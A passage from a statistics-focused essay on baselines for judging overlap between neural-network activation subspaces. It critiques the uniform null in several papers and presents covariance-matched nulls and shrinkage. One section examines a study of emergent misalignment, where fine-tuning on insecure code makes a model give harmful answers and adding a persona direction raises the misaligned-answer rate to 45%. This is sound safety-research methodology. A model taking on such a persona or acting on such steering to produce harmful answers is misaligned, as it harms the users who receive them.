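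Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a better reasoner, can change the anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues found that, at the layer of greatest apparent sharing, BLOOM-560M needed 20 components to explain 98% of the variance, while its instruction-tuned version needed only 2. A baseline computed from the base model would be badly wrong for the tuned one.

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined the coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose average activation was unusually far from zero, about 4% of the total. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions changed which coordinates met this criterion more than reinforcement learning did. Removing these coordinates from the fine-tuned model raised its perplexity from 10 to over two million, while removing the same number of other coordinates at random raised it to 38.

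This result is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's findings because they set coordinates to zero one at a time, whereas Jha and colleagues removed dozens from every block. High-activation coordinates may well be essential as a group. But if a model depends on them for all text, two concepts that both involve them may have nothing more specific in common.

### The expected cosine between unrelated directions

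How much chance overlap does anisotropy produce? Suppose x and y are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. Such vectors arise naturally. If two groups of prompts don't really differ, the difference between their average activations is sampling noise, and with enough prompts this noise is approximately Gaussian with a covariance proportional to Σ. The squared cosine between x and y is

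cos² = (xᵀy)² / (|x|² |y|²).

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, derives its expected value for a general covariance:

1. Hold x fixed. Because y has covariance Σ, the average of (xᵀy)² is xᵀΣx.
2. Average over x as well. The numerator becomes tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ.
3. The average squared length of each vector is tr(Σ), the sum of the eigenvalues.
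4. Replace each squared length in the denominator by its average.

The result is

expected cos² ≈ tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)² = 1/PR,

where PR is the participation ratio. The uniform null gives 1/d instead, so it understates the expected squared cosine by a factor of d/PR. In a 4,096-dimensional space with a participation ratio of 15, the typical cosine is 1/√15, or 0.26. The uniform null gives 0.016. In squared cosines, the difference is a factor of 273.

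Step 4 is an approximation that works best when the participation ratio is large. If the variance lies evenly in 15 dimensions, the typical cosine is exactly 0.26. If instead one direction carries about a quarter of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other 4,095, the participation ratio is also 15, but the typical cosine is closer to 0.20. That is still more than twelve times the uniform value.

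Chance overlap does not necessarily fall as a network gets larger. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, a 4,096-dimensional space has a participation ratio of only 48 and a typical cosine of 0.14. If the eigenvalues fall off faster than 1/i, the participation ratio approaches a fixed limit as d grows. The expected squared cosine under the uniform null keeps falling as 1/d, so the apparent multiple of chance keeps rising.

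*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* also gives a version for two vectors with different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂:

expected cos² ≈ tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr(Σ₁) tr(Σ₂)).

The expected squared cosine reduces to 1/d if either covariance is isotropic, regardless of the other. Comparing a real concept direction with uniformly random ones therefore gives cosines of about 1/√d even in an extremely anisotropic network, so this check can't reveal that the uniform null is too low.

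The covariance in these formulas is that of the extracted directions, which depends on how they are extracted. For a difference of means, the sampling noise follows Σ. For a linear probe, whose weights are proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, the noise follows the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ_W, so chance overlap arises mainly along directions of low variance. Regularisation weakens this effect by penalising large weights. A participation ratio computed from the activations is therefore the wrong correction for probe weights.

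### What an uncentred mean adds

So far the vectors have had mean zero. If they share a nonzero mean μ, their cosines are not only larger in magnitude but positive on average:

average cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr(Σ)).

A nonzero mean raises the average cosine between random activations, even if their deviations from the mean are isotropic. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the total variance, for instance, the average cosine is about 0.9. Replacing Σ with Σ + μμᵀ in the earlier formula gives the expected squared cosine, so the mean acts like one more direction of high variance.

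The average cosine between random activations, which many papers use to measure anisotropy, mixes the two effects. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But explaining 98% of the variance takes 3,477 components in OPT and only two in Qwen3. Subtracting the mean removes most of the similarity in OPT, while Qwen3's activations still lie almost entirely in a plane.

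Timkey and van Schijndel make a related distinction for single coordinates. A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine but does not affect which pairs are most alike. A coordinate with a mean of zero and a very large variance does not raise every cosine, but it does affect which pairs are most alike. They recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This corrects both problems when they come from individual coordinates, but not when the high-variance direction combines many coordinates.

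The mean activation μ can affect a claim of sharing, depending on how the researcher found the directions. A constant μ cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from another, or subtracts the activations for the two prompts in a matched pair. It remains when the researcher directly compares the average activations for two concepts, or uses the leading components of uncentred data. Participation ratios also need centred data, because the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes for text embeddings.

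Even after centring, a few directions can distort comparisons. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tests this by removing directions from the embeddings. With GPT-2 embeddings, other similarity measures outperformed cosine similarity by 0.148. Removing the ten leading directions reduced this advantage to 0.016, while removing ten random directions raised it to 0.21.

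### From single directions to subspaces

A toy model extends the argument to subspaces. Suppose that all the variance lies evenly in m of the d dimensions, and that two concepts have k-dimensional subspaces with random orientations within those m dimensions. The symmetry argument for uniformly random subspaces still applies, with m in place of d:

expected overlap score = k/m.

Suppose activations have d = 5,120 dimensions but vary only within a subspace of m = 8 dimensions. Two subspaces of dimension k = 4, drawn independently at random from within those eight dimensions, have an expected overlap of k/m = 0.5. The uniform null predicts k/d = 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The two subspaces therefore overlap 640 times as much as "chance", but only because both lie in the eight dimensions in which all activations vary.

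The covariance of real activations has uneven eigenvalues, so PCA can produce even more overlap than in the toy model. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so if the activations for two unrelated sets of text have the same covariance, their leading components will be nearly the same given enough data. The overlap score then approaches 1, although the components may be unrelated to what distinguishes either set from other text.

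Holmström and colleagues found that this kind of selection made one measure of sharing between languages misleading. The measure reduces activations to the components that hold 98% of the variance, then checks how often a token fits another language's distribution better than its own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 out of 1. But those components span just two dimensions, and within them a probe could identify the language no better than chance. In the remaining dimensions, which the measure discards, probes identified the language with 96 to 99% accuracy.

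### The persona subspaces

A language model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf argues that such fine-tuning exploits a representation of the writer's character that the model already has. Part of the evidence is that the persona subspaces of four domains overlap by 0.513, which is 657 times the uniform null.

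Nadaf extracted these subspaces from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. For each of 12 questions per domain, the model wrote one answer under a neutral system prompt. It then processed this answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. Taking this difference for each question at each of 24 layers gave 288 vectors per domain, and their four leading singular vectors span the domain's persona subspace.

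Nadaf built subspaces for style and topic in the same way, using contrasts such as formal versus casual writing. The last column of the table gives the m at which the toy model would produce the same overlap.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of the uniform null | Typical angle | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 45° | 7.8 |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 | 25° | 5.0 |
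| Topic | 0.455 | 582 | 50° | 8.8 |

All three contrasts exceed the uniform null several hundredfold, so the figure of 657 does not distinguish persona from the other contrasts. It may reflect a shared persona, similar wording in the prompts for different domains, a few directions along which most differences between prompts fall, or a mixture of these.

The toy model only illustrates a risk. It doesn't measure the effective dimension of Nadaf's data or closely fit them. With m = 8, the overlap would have a standard deviation of about 0.085 across pairs of domains, whereas the six persona pairs all lie between 0.479 and 0.545. A uniform mean shift can't explain the overlap, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. The relevant covariance is that of the difference vectors, including differences unrelated to persona.

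The overlap score also weights all four dimensions equally, although the leading direction alone accounts for 43 to 50% of the difference vectors' total squared length in each domain. I calculated these shares from the stable ranks that Nadaf reports (the total squared length divided by the part along the leading direction). A histogram of the principal angles would show whether the domains share this dominant direction or mostly the weaker ones.

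The label permutations are a more demanding comparison because they use real subspaces from the same network. Persona showed no more sharing than style (p = 0.9885) but more than topic (p = 0.0017). Each test shuffles the labels of only eight subspaces, which can be divided into two groups of four in just 70 ways, so an exact p-value can't be below 1/70, or about 0.014. The topic result would still pass the usual 0.05 threshold, but it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

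Nadaf regards the comparison with style as unfair because the contrast between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine as in code, which is enough to make style subspaces overlap. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the headline result. The contrast between a reckless and a cautious writer may be similar across domains too, and the uniform null does not account for that.

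The paper instead uses a containment test to check whether persona is merely a kind of style. Nadaf merged the four subspaces for each contrast into an eight-dimensional core and measured the overlap between cores. Persona overlapped with style by 0.182 and with topic by 0.097. Both are below the 0.30 limit Nadaf set in advance, so most of the persona core lies outside the other two.

The overlap between the cores of supposedly different concepts seems to be a better baseline than the uniform null. For eight-dimensional subspaces, the uniform null predicts an overlap of 0.0016, but these cores overlap 62 to 117 times as much. The persona subspaces of different domains overlap 2.8 times as much as the persona and style cores do, and 5.3 times as much as the persona and topic cores do. This comparison is rough because the subspaces differ in dimension and each core pools four domains, but a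 factor of three to five is a more credible estimate of the excess overlap than the uniform null's 657.

In another experiment, Nadaf used a more realistic null. Three models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice had shifted in directions with a similarity of 0.90. The chance value for random directions is 0.014, but randomly generated weight updates put through the same processing gave 0.11. This second null is about eight times higher than the first, but still far below the measured similarity.

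Nadaf also removed persona subspaces, extracted separately at three layers, from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the leading persona direction to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. These results indicate that the persona subspace influences harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how much of that subspace the four domains share.

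The random control for the removal has the same weakness as the uniform null. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. The removal could therefore have worked partly because it took away directions the model uses heavily. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control matched for this. The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have affected more than a general tendency towards misalignment.

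Other nulls could show where the overlap of 0.513 comes from. Quigley pairs the covariance-matched null with the coordinate shuffle, which removes the correlations between coordinates. If both were applied to the difference vectors, a high overlap after the shuffle would point to a few coordinates with large values. If the observed overlap exceeded the shuffled value but matched the covariance-matched one, correlations between coordinates would be enough to explain it. An observed overlap above both would be evidence of further structure, although that structure could still come from the similar wording of the prompts.

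### Correct and incorrect answers

Jha and colleagues used an isotropic null to interpret a near-maximal overlap between two subspaces. They had a model generate correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and extracted a subspace from the activations for each set of solutions. They did this separately for the coordinates with unusually large average activations, which they call coherence channels, and for the remaining coordinates, which they call reasoning channels. The overlap between the correct and incorrect subspaces was almost 1 in the coherence channels and lower in the reasoning channels.

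Their measure is the square root of the overlap score. They prove the l/d formula for uniformly random subspaces, note that it gives a value near zero in a large space, and conclude that an overlap near 1 reflects "mathematically profound shared structure". The proof is correct, but uniformly random subspaces are a poor model of these activations.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 coordinates per layer, and in the pretrained model the criterion selects about 4.2% of them, or roughly 65, as coherence channels. Random 16-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.10 on this measure if drawn from the full space, but about 0.50 if confined to those 65 coordinates. Two 65-dimensional subspaces confined to them would each span all 65 coordinates, so they would score exactly 1 whatever the activations were. There are over 1,400 reasoning channels, which leaves far more room for two subspaces to differ.

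The way the researchers selected the coherence channels raises the expected overlap further. These coordinates have large average activations, and the correct and incorrect solutions come from the same model working on the same problems. Both subspaces would therefore contain a direction close to the common mean without centring, and would still tend to contain the directions that vary most in mathematical text after centring. A covariance-matched null for the coherence channels would probably produce high overlaps too.

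A more informative test would be to shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the solutions to each problem and extract the subspaces again. If the shuffled overlap were also close to 1, the original overlap would show only that both kinds of solution use the coherence channels in much the same way. That would support the researchers' more modest claim that these channels barely distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. The same shuffle in the reasoning channels would show whether the lower overlap there is related to correctness, or whether any two sets of solutions would overlap as little because their subspaces are harder to estimate.

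## Drawing random subspaces from the activations' own covariance

For anisotropic activations, a fairer baseline is equally anisotropic. The covariance-matched null draws random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so they point most often where the activations vary most. The null distribution then includes any overlap that comes only from this unequal spread.

### The procedure

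Suppose a researcher has measured the overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces. The null distribution takes five steps:

1. Collect a reference sample of n activations, subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Draw k independent vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
3. Orthonormalise these vectors to get a basis for one random subspace.
4. Draw a second subspace in the same way and compute the same statistic as for the real pair.
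5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times and compare the real value with the results.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of neurons in monkeys, gives a formula for step 2:

v = U√S z,

where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of Σ, S is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues and z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each draw therefore has a random component along every eigenvector, scaled by the standard deviation of the data along it. The study motivates this with two neurons that tend to fire together. Uniformly random directions would often point towards one neuron firing without the other, which seldom happens.

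In a large network, the researcher can draw random vectors without computing the d × d covariance matrix Σ. If X is the table of centred activations, with one row for each of n inputs, and w is a list of n independent standard Gaussian numbers, then Xᵀw/√n is a random weighted sum of the centred activations and has exactly the covariance Σ.

The reference covariance has to suit how the researcher found the directions. For example, if the directions are principal components of the activation differences between matched prompts, the reference should be the covariance of those differences. For probe weights, it should be the inverse of the within-class covariance.

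The expected squared cosine between two single draws is about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, but subspaces have no equally simple formula. Wang and Townsend (2026), in *Beyond Singular Value Gaps in Randomized Subspace Approximation*, analyse an algorithm that finds a matrix's leading directions by multiplying it by random Gaussian vectors. If the matrix is the square root of Σ, the products are the same draws as in step 2. Wang and Townsend derive the exact distribution of the largest angle between the leading components and the span of the draws. This distribution depends on all the eigenvalues. If three directions hold 99% of the variance in equal shares, Wang and Townsend's bound implies that the span of four random draws comes within 17 degrees of containing all three at least half the time. Two random subspaces that both come this close must overlap heavily.

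A common shortcut is to draw only from the leading principal components. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits vectors that researchers add to activations to steer a model, uses random directions within the top eight components as one of its three nulls. These directions have a typical cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35, with each other, whether the first component holds 20% of the variance or 90%. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* avoids restricting draws to the leading components because doing so would leave out many possible representations and distort the estimated probability of finding one by chance.

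### The motor-cortex study and the alignment index

The null comes from neuroscience. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) asked whether monkeys use the same neural dimensions to prepare a reach and to carry it out. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. On each trial, the monkey saw one of eight targets, waited for a cue and then reached. Each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, so the population's activity at any moment is a vector, much like an activation in a network. They ran PCA separately on 300 milliseconds of preparation and 300 milliseconds of movement, and kept the top ten components of each.

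Their measure of overlap is the alignment index:

A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀),

where the columns of D are the ten movement components, C is the covariance during preparation and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are its ten largest eigenvalues. The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture. The denominator is the most that any ten-dimensional subspace could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

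The alignment index weights directions by variance, whereas the overlap score weights them equally. Suppose condition A has variances of 8, 2 and 1 along three axes, so its two leading components are the first two axes. If condition B's two leading components are the second and third axes, the overlap score is 0.5. But B's components capture only 2 + 1 = 3 units of A's variance, out of a possible 8 + 2 = 10, so the alignment index is 0.3. The index is lower because B's components exclude the axis along which A varies most.

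The index can also change when the two conditions swap roles. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of brain-computer interfaces, averages the values from both orderings. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* drops the variance weighting, which makes its index identical to the overlap score. The index also depends on the number of components, k. As *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out, the index is always 1 if k equals the number of neurons. With k = 1, it may be low because the leading directions differ, even if the conditions share many others.

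The alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. This could have happened by chance, since random subspaces of a large space are often nearly orthogonal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore estimated the covariance of neural activity across all times in the task, drew 10,000 random subspaces from it and calculated their alignment indices. The real index was lower than the random ones, so the preparation and movement subspaces were closer to orthogonal than two random draws from the space the neurons use. Four existing models of motor cortex predicted more alignment than the researchers found.

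The uniform null would have obscured this result, because two random ten-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap score of only 0.08 in 127 dimensions and 0.10 in 98. A value near zero would have looked close to chance. Ignoring anisotropy therefore raises the risk of missing real separation, as well as the risk of falsely claiming sharing.

### Claims of sharing and claims of separation

An overlap in the upper tail of the null distribution is evidence of sharing, and one in the lower tail of the same distribution is evidence of separation. However, a reference sample that works well for testing separation can make sharing impossible to detect.

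Suppose two conditions each vary evenly along 10 dimensions, and a researcher pools their data to estimate the covariance. If the conditions' subspaces are orthogonal, the pooled data fill 20 dimensions evenly. Random 10-dimensional subspaces then overlap by 0.5 on average, and the observed overlap of 0 is clearly lower. If the conditions' subspaces are identical, the pooled data fill only those 10 dimensions. Every random draw of 10 vectors then spans the same subspace, so the null overlap is always 1, and the observed overlap of 1 can't exceed it.

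To test for sharing, the reference sample should therefore cover much more than the two concepts. Ordinary text is a reasonable choice for a language model. A broad sample also limits how much the concepts contribute to the baseline. If half the reference prompts elicit refusals and half elicit compliance, the difference between the two groups' mean activations adds variance along the refusal direction, and the random draws will be biased towards it.

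### Three nulls for word embeddings

Quigley studies word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector, here with 300 coordinates. To find out which property of the data produces a result, Quigley uses the covariance-matched null together with the isotropic null and the coordinate-permuted null, which shuffles each coordinate separately across words.

Neither the covariance-matched null nor the permuted null is simply a stricter version of the other. A Gaussian keeps the correlations but loses unusual distributions within a coordinate, such as a few extreme values. Permutation does the opposite. A researcher can therefore learn from which of the two the data depart from:

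| Compared with the covariance-matched null | Compared with the coordinate-permuted null | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Similar | The values within each coordinate are enough to explain the result |
| Similar | Different | The covariance is enough to explain the result |
| Different | Different | The result involves structure that neither null keeps, or a combination of the two |

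Quigley applied the nulls to GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings. One statistic was local dimension, estimated from the distances between a word and its 20 nearest neighbours. In samples of 2,000 words, the estimate was 26 for GloVe and 27 for Word2Vec, compared with 61 and 71 under the covariance-matched null. Both differences exceed 100 standard deviations of the null, and the differences from the permuted null are about as large. This pattern matches the last row of the table. The absolute numbers mean little, because the estimator gives 61 and 71 even for Gaussian data that fill all 300 dimensions. Only the comparison with the nulls shows that the embeddings have unusually low local dimension.

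The covariance explained some other apparent findings. Earlier researchers had taken a low value of a certain distance ratio as evidence of tree-like structure. The ratio was low for GloVe (0.095) and Word2Vec (0.086), but Gaussian data with the same covariance gave similar values (0.107 and 0.100), at most two standard deviations away. In Word2Vec, the number of neighbours of the best-connected word exceeded the permuted null by 8.5 standard deviations but the covariance-matched null by only 2.6, as in the middle row. The isotropic null could not have separated these cases in GloVe, because every statistic there differed from it by more than three standard deviations.

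Quigley treats a difference of three standard deviations as meaningful but warns against relying on results near that threshold. The standard deviation covers only the spread of the null draws, not the uncertainty in the measured value. Two samples of words from the same embeddings differed by about three null standard deviations in two of the statistics. Quigley estimates that a safe threshold would be nearer seven, though this is rough because it rests on a single repeated sample. The same problem affects overlaps between subspaces, since a different set of prompts would give somewhat different subspaces.

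### Massive activations saturate the null

The covariance-matched null fails if so much of the variance lies along one direction that nearly all random draws point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, ran into this problem while studying how language models represent refusal and moral judgement. In two of the models, a massive activation (a single coordinate with extremely large values) dominated the variance.

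| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| 95th percentile of the cosine under the null | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio after standardising | 39 | 89 | 94 |

On Qwen, two directions would need a cosine above 0.995, an angle of less than 6 degrees, to count as more similar than chance. The measured directions for ethics and morality had a cosine of 0.90, well within the null distribution. That is a poor reason to conclude that the two concepts are unrelated, because no realistic pair of estimated directions could pass this test.

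The largest coordinate seems to be only part of the explanation. If one coordinate held 59% of the variance and the rest were spread evenly over thousands of others, the 95th percentile would be about 0.74. With 32%, it would be about 0.5. The participation ratios imply that the variance is more concentrated than this, with nearly all of it along one direction in Qwen and about 80% in Llama. Either other large coordinates vary with the largest one, or the variance shares and participation ratios come from different samples of activations.

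Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to standardise each coordinate, then recompute both the real directions and the null. The standard deviations should come from the same token position and prompt format as the directions, and should exclude attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of the text's content. Standardising raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. The alternative is to remove every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. Either fix can be checked on a model without massive activations, where it should leave the conclusion unchanged, as standardising did in OLMo.

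The two repairs, standardising and removing the dominant coordinates, can disagree. One of Reblitz-Richardson's tests measured how much of the refusal direction lies in a subspace of moral concepts, compared with control directions. After standardisation, the projection was 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the controls, so refusal appeared to be related to morality. With the dominant coordinates removed, it was 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, which suggests the reverse. The repairs disagreed in this way in both Qwen and Llama.

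The value for refusal barely changed, so the disagreement comes from the baseline. These numbers don't show which baseline is right. Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that carry mostly noise, and it can flatten anisotropy that the network uses. Removing coordinates discards whatever the model stores in them, and it may leave other directions that still dominate. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case and that researchers should measure at another token position or with another prompt format.

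Llama's dominant coordinate distorts the covariance at tokens within the request, but not at the token just before the model begins its answer. Standardising raises the participation ratio from 1.5 to 89 within the request, but only from about 10 to 14 just before the answer. A covariance from one position can therefore be a poor baseline for directions from another.

### A positive control that falls below the null

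The token just before the answer has a different problem. Reblitz-Richardson calls it the decision site, because this is where the model's tendency to refuse or comply is measured. Its activations have few effective dimensions in all four models:

| Model | Participation ratio at the decision site | Participation ratio within the request |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 40 to 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 33 to 42 |
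| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 27 to 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | Not measured |

The last column gives ranges because the activation can be taken at the last token of the request or averaged over the request's tokens.

Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional moral subspace in OLMo from differences of means on several datasets of moral content. The positive control used held-out moral directions, which should fit this subspace well if the test works. Their projections onto it had lengths of 0.40 to 0.47, where 1 means that a direction lies entirely in the subspace. These lengths were all below 0.557, the 95th percentile under the covariance-matched null.

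The small number of dimensions explains why. In a space with m equally important dimensions, a random unit vector has a projection of about √(3/m) onto a three-dimensional subspace. With m = 14.7, this is 0.45. The moral directions therefore fit the moral subspace no better than typical random directions do. A low projection for the refusal direction would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the test fails to detect even directions that are moral by construction.

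Massive activations are not the cause here. The largest coordinate at OLMo's decision site accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and standardising lowers the 95th percentile only from 0.557 to 0.52. Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing a positive control with the null at every position and drawing no conclusion about absence where the control falls below the null.

A low participation ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the test will fail. The ratio also depends on sample size, since n activations can't give a ratio above n − 1. Reblitz-Richardson therefore shuffles each coordinate across texts, recomputes the ratio and uses the result as a reference. The ratios at the decision sites are only 4 to 8% of this reference. But the test still worked in GPT-OSS-20B, which is at 8%, where the moral directions scored 0.53 against a null value of 0.48. A rule based only on the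 participation ratio would have wrongly excluded this site.

Few dimensions also make separation hard to establish. At OLMo's decision site, the cosine between the directions for refusal and moral judgement was about 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 under the null. This shows that the two directions share no more than random ones do. Reblitz-Richardson reads it as active separation, but that would require an unusually low cosine. With a 95th percentile of 0.41, roughly a third of random pairs would have a cosine of 0.10 or less, so the result is what one would expect from two unrelated directions.

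### Too few activations to estimate the covariance

A language model's activations often have more coordinates than the researcher has inputs. The sample covariance of n activations has a rank of at most n − 1, so all draws from it lie in a subspace with at most n − 1 dimensions. With 240 texts and 4,096 coordinates, for example, random ten-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of at least 10/239, or 0.042, even if the true distribution is isotropic. Under the uniform null, the expected overlap is 0.0024. The higher baseline makes it harder to show that two subspaces share directions, and too easy to conclude that they are separate.

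The second problem may affect *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 726 neurons from people playing a video game in which they chased prey. They mapped how each neuron's firing depended on the player's position and on the prey's position. The alignment indices between maps for the player and for other characters ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. To test for separation, the researchers drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance of the two sets of maps combined. The real indices were significantly lower than those for the random subspaces, and the researchers concluded that the brain represents the characters in largely separate subspaces.

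Each map has only 36 positions, so the covariance for one character has a rank of at most 35, in a space of 726 dimensions. Two sets of maps of only independent noise would lie in almost orthogonal subspaces. Random draws from their pooled covariance would be confined to about 70 dimensions and would overlap much more, so pure noise could pass this test for separation.

The study's own checks suggest that noise affects the comparison. Chericoni and colleagues repeatedly split the data in half and compared the covariance matrices. The player's maps from the two halves were more alike than the maps for the player and the chosen prey in only 48% of the splits. The player-prey comparison used the same trials for both maps, which may have raised their similarity. Even so, the data hardly show that the player's maps resemble each other more than they resemble the prey's. A decoder trained on one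 character's position also worked for others, which is separate evidence of structure, but the low alignment indices alone are weak evidence of separate codes.

To support a claim of separation, the measured alignment therefore needs to be compared with a ceiling as well as the null. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* notes that even two datasets from the same subspace can have an alignment index below 1 because of noise or limited data. It estimates how well parts of the same condition align and compares the alignment between the two conditions with that value.

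The standard remedy for a rank-deficient covariance is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with an isotropic matrix. In the Ledoit–Wolf version that Quigley uses,

Σ_LW = (1 − α)Σ + α (tr(Σ)/d) I,

where I is the identity matrix and the method chooses α, between 0 and 1, from the data. The result always has full rank, but it is more isotropic than the original. For example, if Σ has a participation ratio of 15 in 4,096 dimensions, shrinkage with α = 0.5 raises it to about 59. The expected squared cosine between random directions falls from 0.067 to 0.017. Shrinkage can thus bring back part of the problem with the uniform null and make sharing too easy to claim.

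Quigley measured this bias on artificial data with an anisotropic covariance and no other structure, so any significant difference from the null was a false positive. With 50 to 200 vectors in 300 dimensions, local dimension was 2.9 to 4.6 standard deviations below the shrunken null, and a measure of neighbourhood overlap was 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations above it.

Comparing the participation ratio of the null draws with that of the real data can reveal either bias. Quigley treats a difference of more than three standard deviations as a sign that the null has failed to reproduce the covariance. GloVe passed with a difference of 1.8 standard deviations, but Word2Vec failed with a difference of 13 because its null draws were more anisotropic than the embeddings. This mismatch biased the test against Quigley's findings, so it didn't undermine them. A null that is too anisotropic also makes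 a test for sharing conservative, while one that is too isotropic can produce false positives. Matching participation ratios don't guarantee matching covariances, so for future work Quigley suggests transforming each set of draws so that its sample covariance equals that of the data.

### Is this null too strict?

One can object that the covariance-matched null takes the covariance as given and so treats as chance the sharing that researchers are looking for. If refusal and flattery both lie along a model's high-variance directions, they do share directions in the literal sense, and changing the activations along those directions may well affect both behaviours. Those directions may even have high variance because so many concepts are represented along them.

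*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of null. It compares six leading directions between models from different families and finds an overlap of 0.698. When the null shuffles the words, the overlap is 0.025, so the models appear to share nearly everything. A stricter null keeps the size of each word's displacement and randomises only its direction. Like a covariance-matched null, it preserves a simpler property that could produce the overlap. It gives 0.636, leaving an excess of 0.063, about 9% of the original overlap. The excess is statistically reliable, with a 95% interval of 0.056 to 0.070.

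The stricter null shows that most of the 0.698 overlap would occur in any data with the same displacement sizes. The full overlap could still matter to researchers who want to know whether a method developed for one model's leading directions might transfer to another. But only the excess of 0.063 over that null supports a claim that the models have learned the same specific relations between words.

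Neuroscientists use similar tests for patterns other than overlap. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* looks for rotating patterns of neural activity in people with paralysis. It compares the recordings with artificial data that have the same means and correlations across neurons, times and words, to test whether the rotations are stronger than these features alone would predict. If they were not, the rotations would still be present in the recordings, but these features would be enough to explain them.

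The covariance-matched null therefore tests whether two concepts share more than random directions with the same covariance would, which is a narrower claim than that they share directions. A paper that uses this null should state the narrower claim and also report the raw overlap, so that readers don't take a failed test as proof that the concepts are separate. For example, if two subspaces overlap by 0.40 and random subspaces with the activations' covariance overlap by 0.35, reporting both numbers lets readers see that the concepts lie largely in the same part of the space and that little of this overlap is specific to them.

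## Using the Marchenko–Pastur law to separate estimated directions from sampling noise

The uniform and covariance-matched nulls both take the measured subspaces as given. But PCA returns components even from pure noise, and when a researcher has fewer inputs than the network has dimensions, many of the components may reflect only sampling noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how large the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix become when the data are pure noise. Researchers can use it to decide which components to keep before they measure overlap.

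### The eigenvalues of pure noise

Suppose that n activations in d dimensions consist entirely of independent noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. All the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are then σ². The eigenvalues of the sample covariance are unequal, because some directions happen to vary more than others in any one sample. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that when n and d are both large and γ = d/n, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between two edges:

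λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)².

Between the edges, the eigenvalue density at x is √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²x). If d is larger than n, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero. The noise need not be Gaussian. The version in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) requires independent entries with the same variance and a finite fourth moment.

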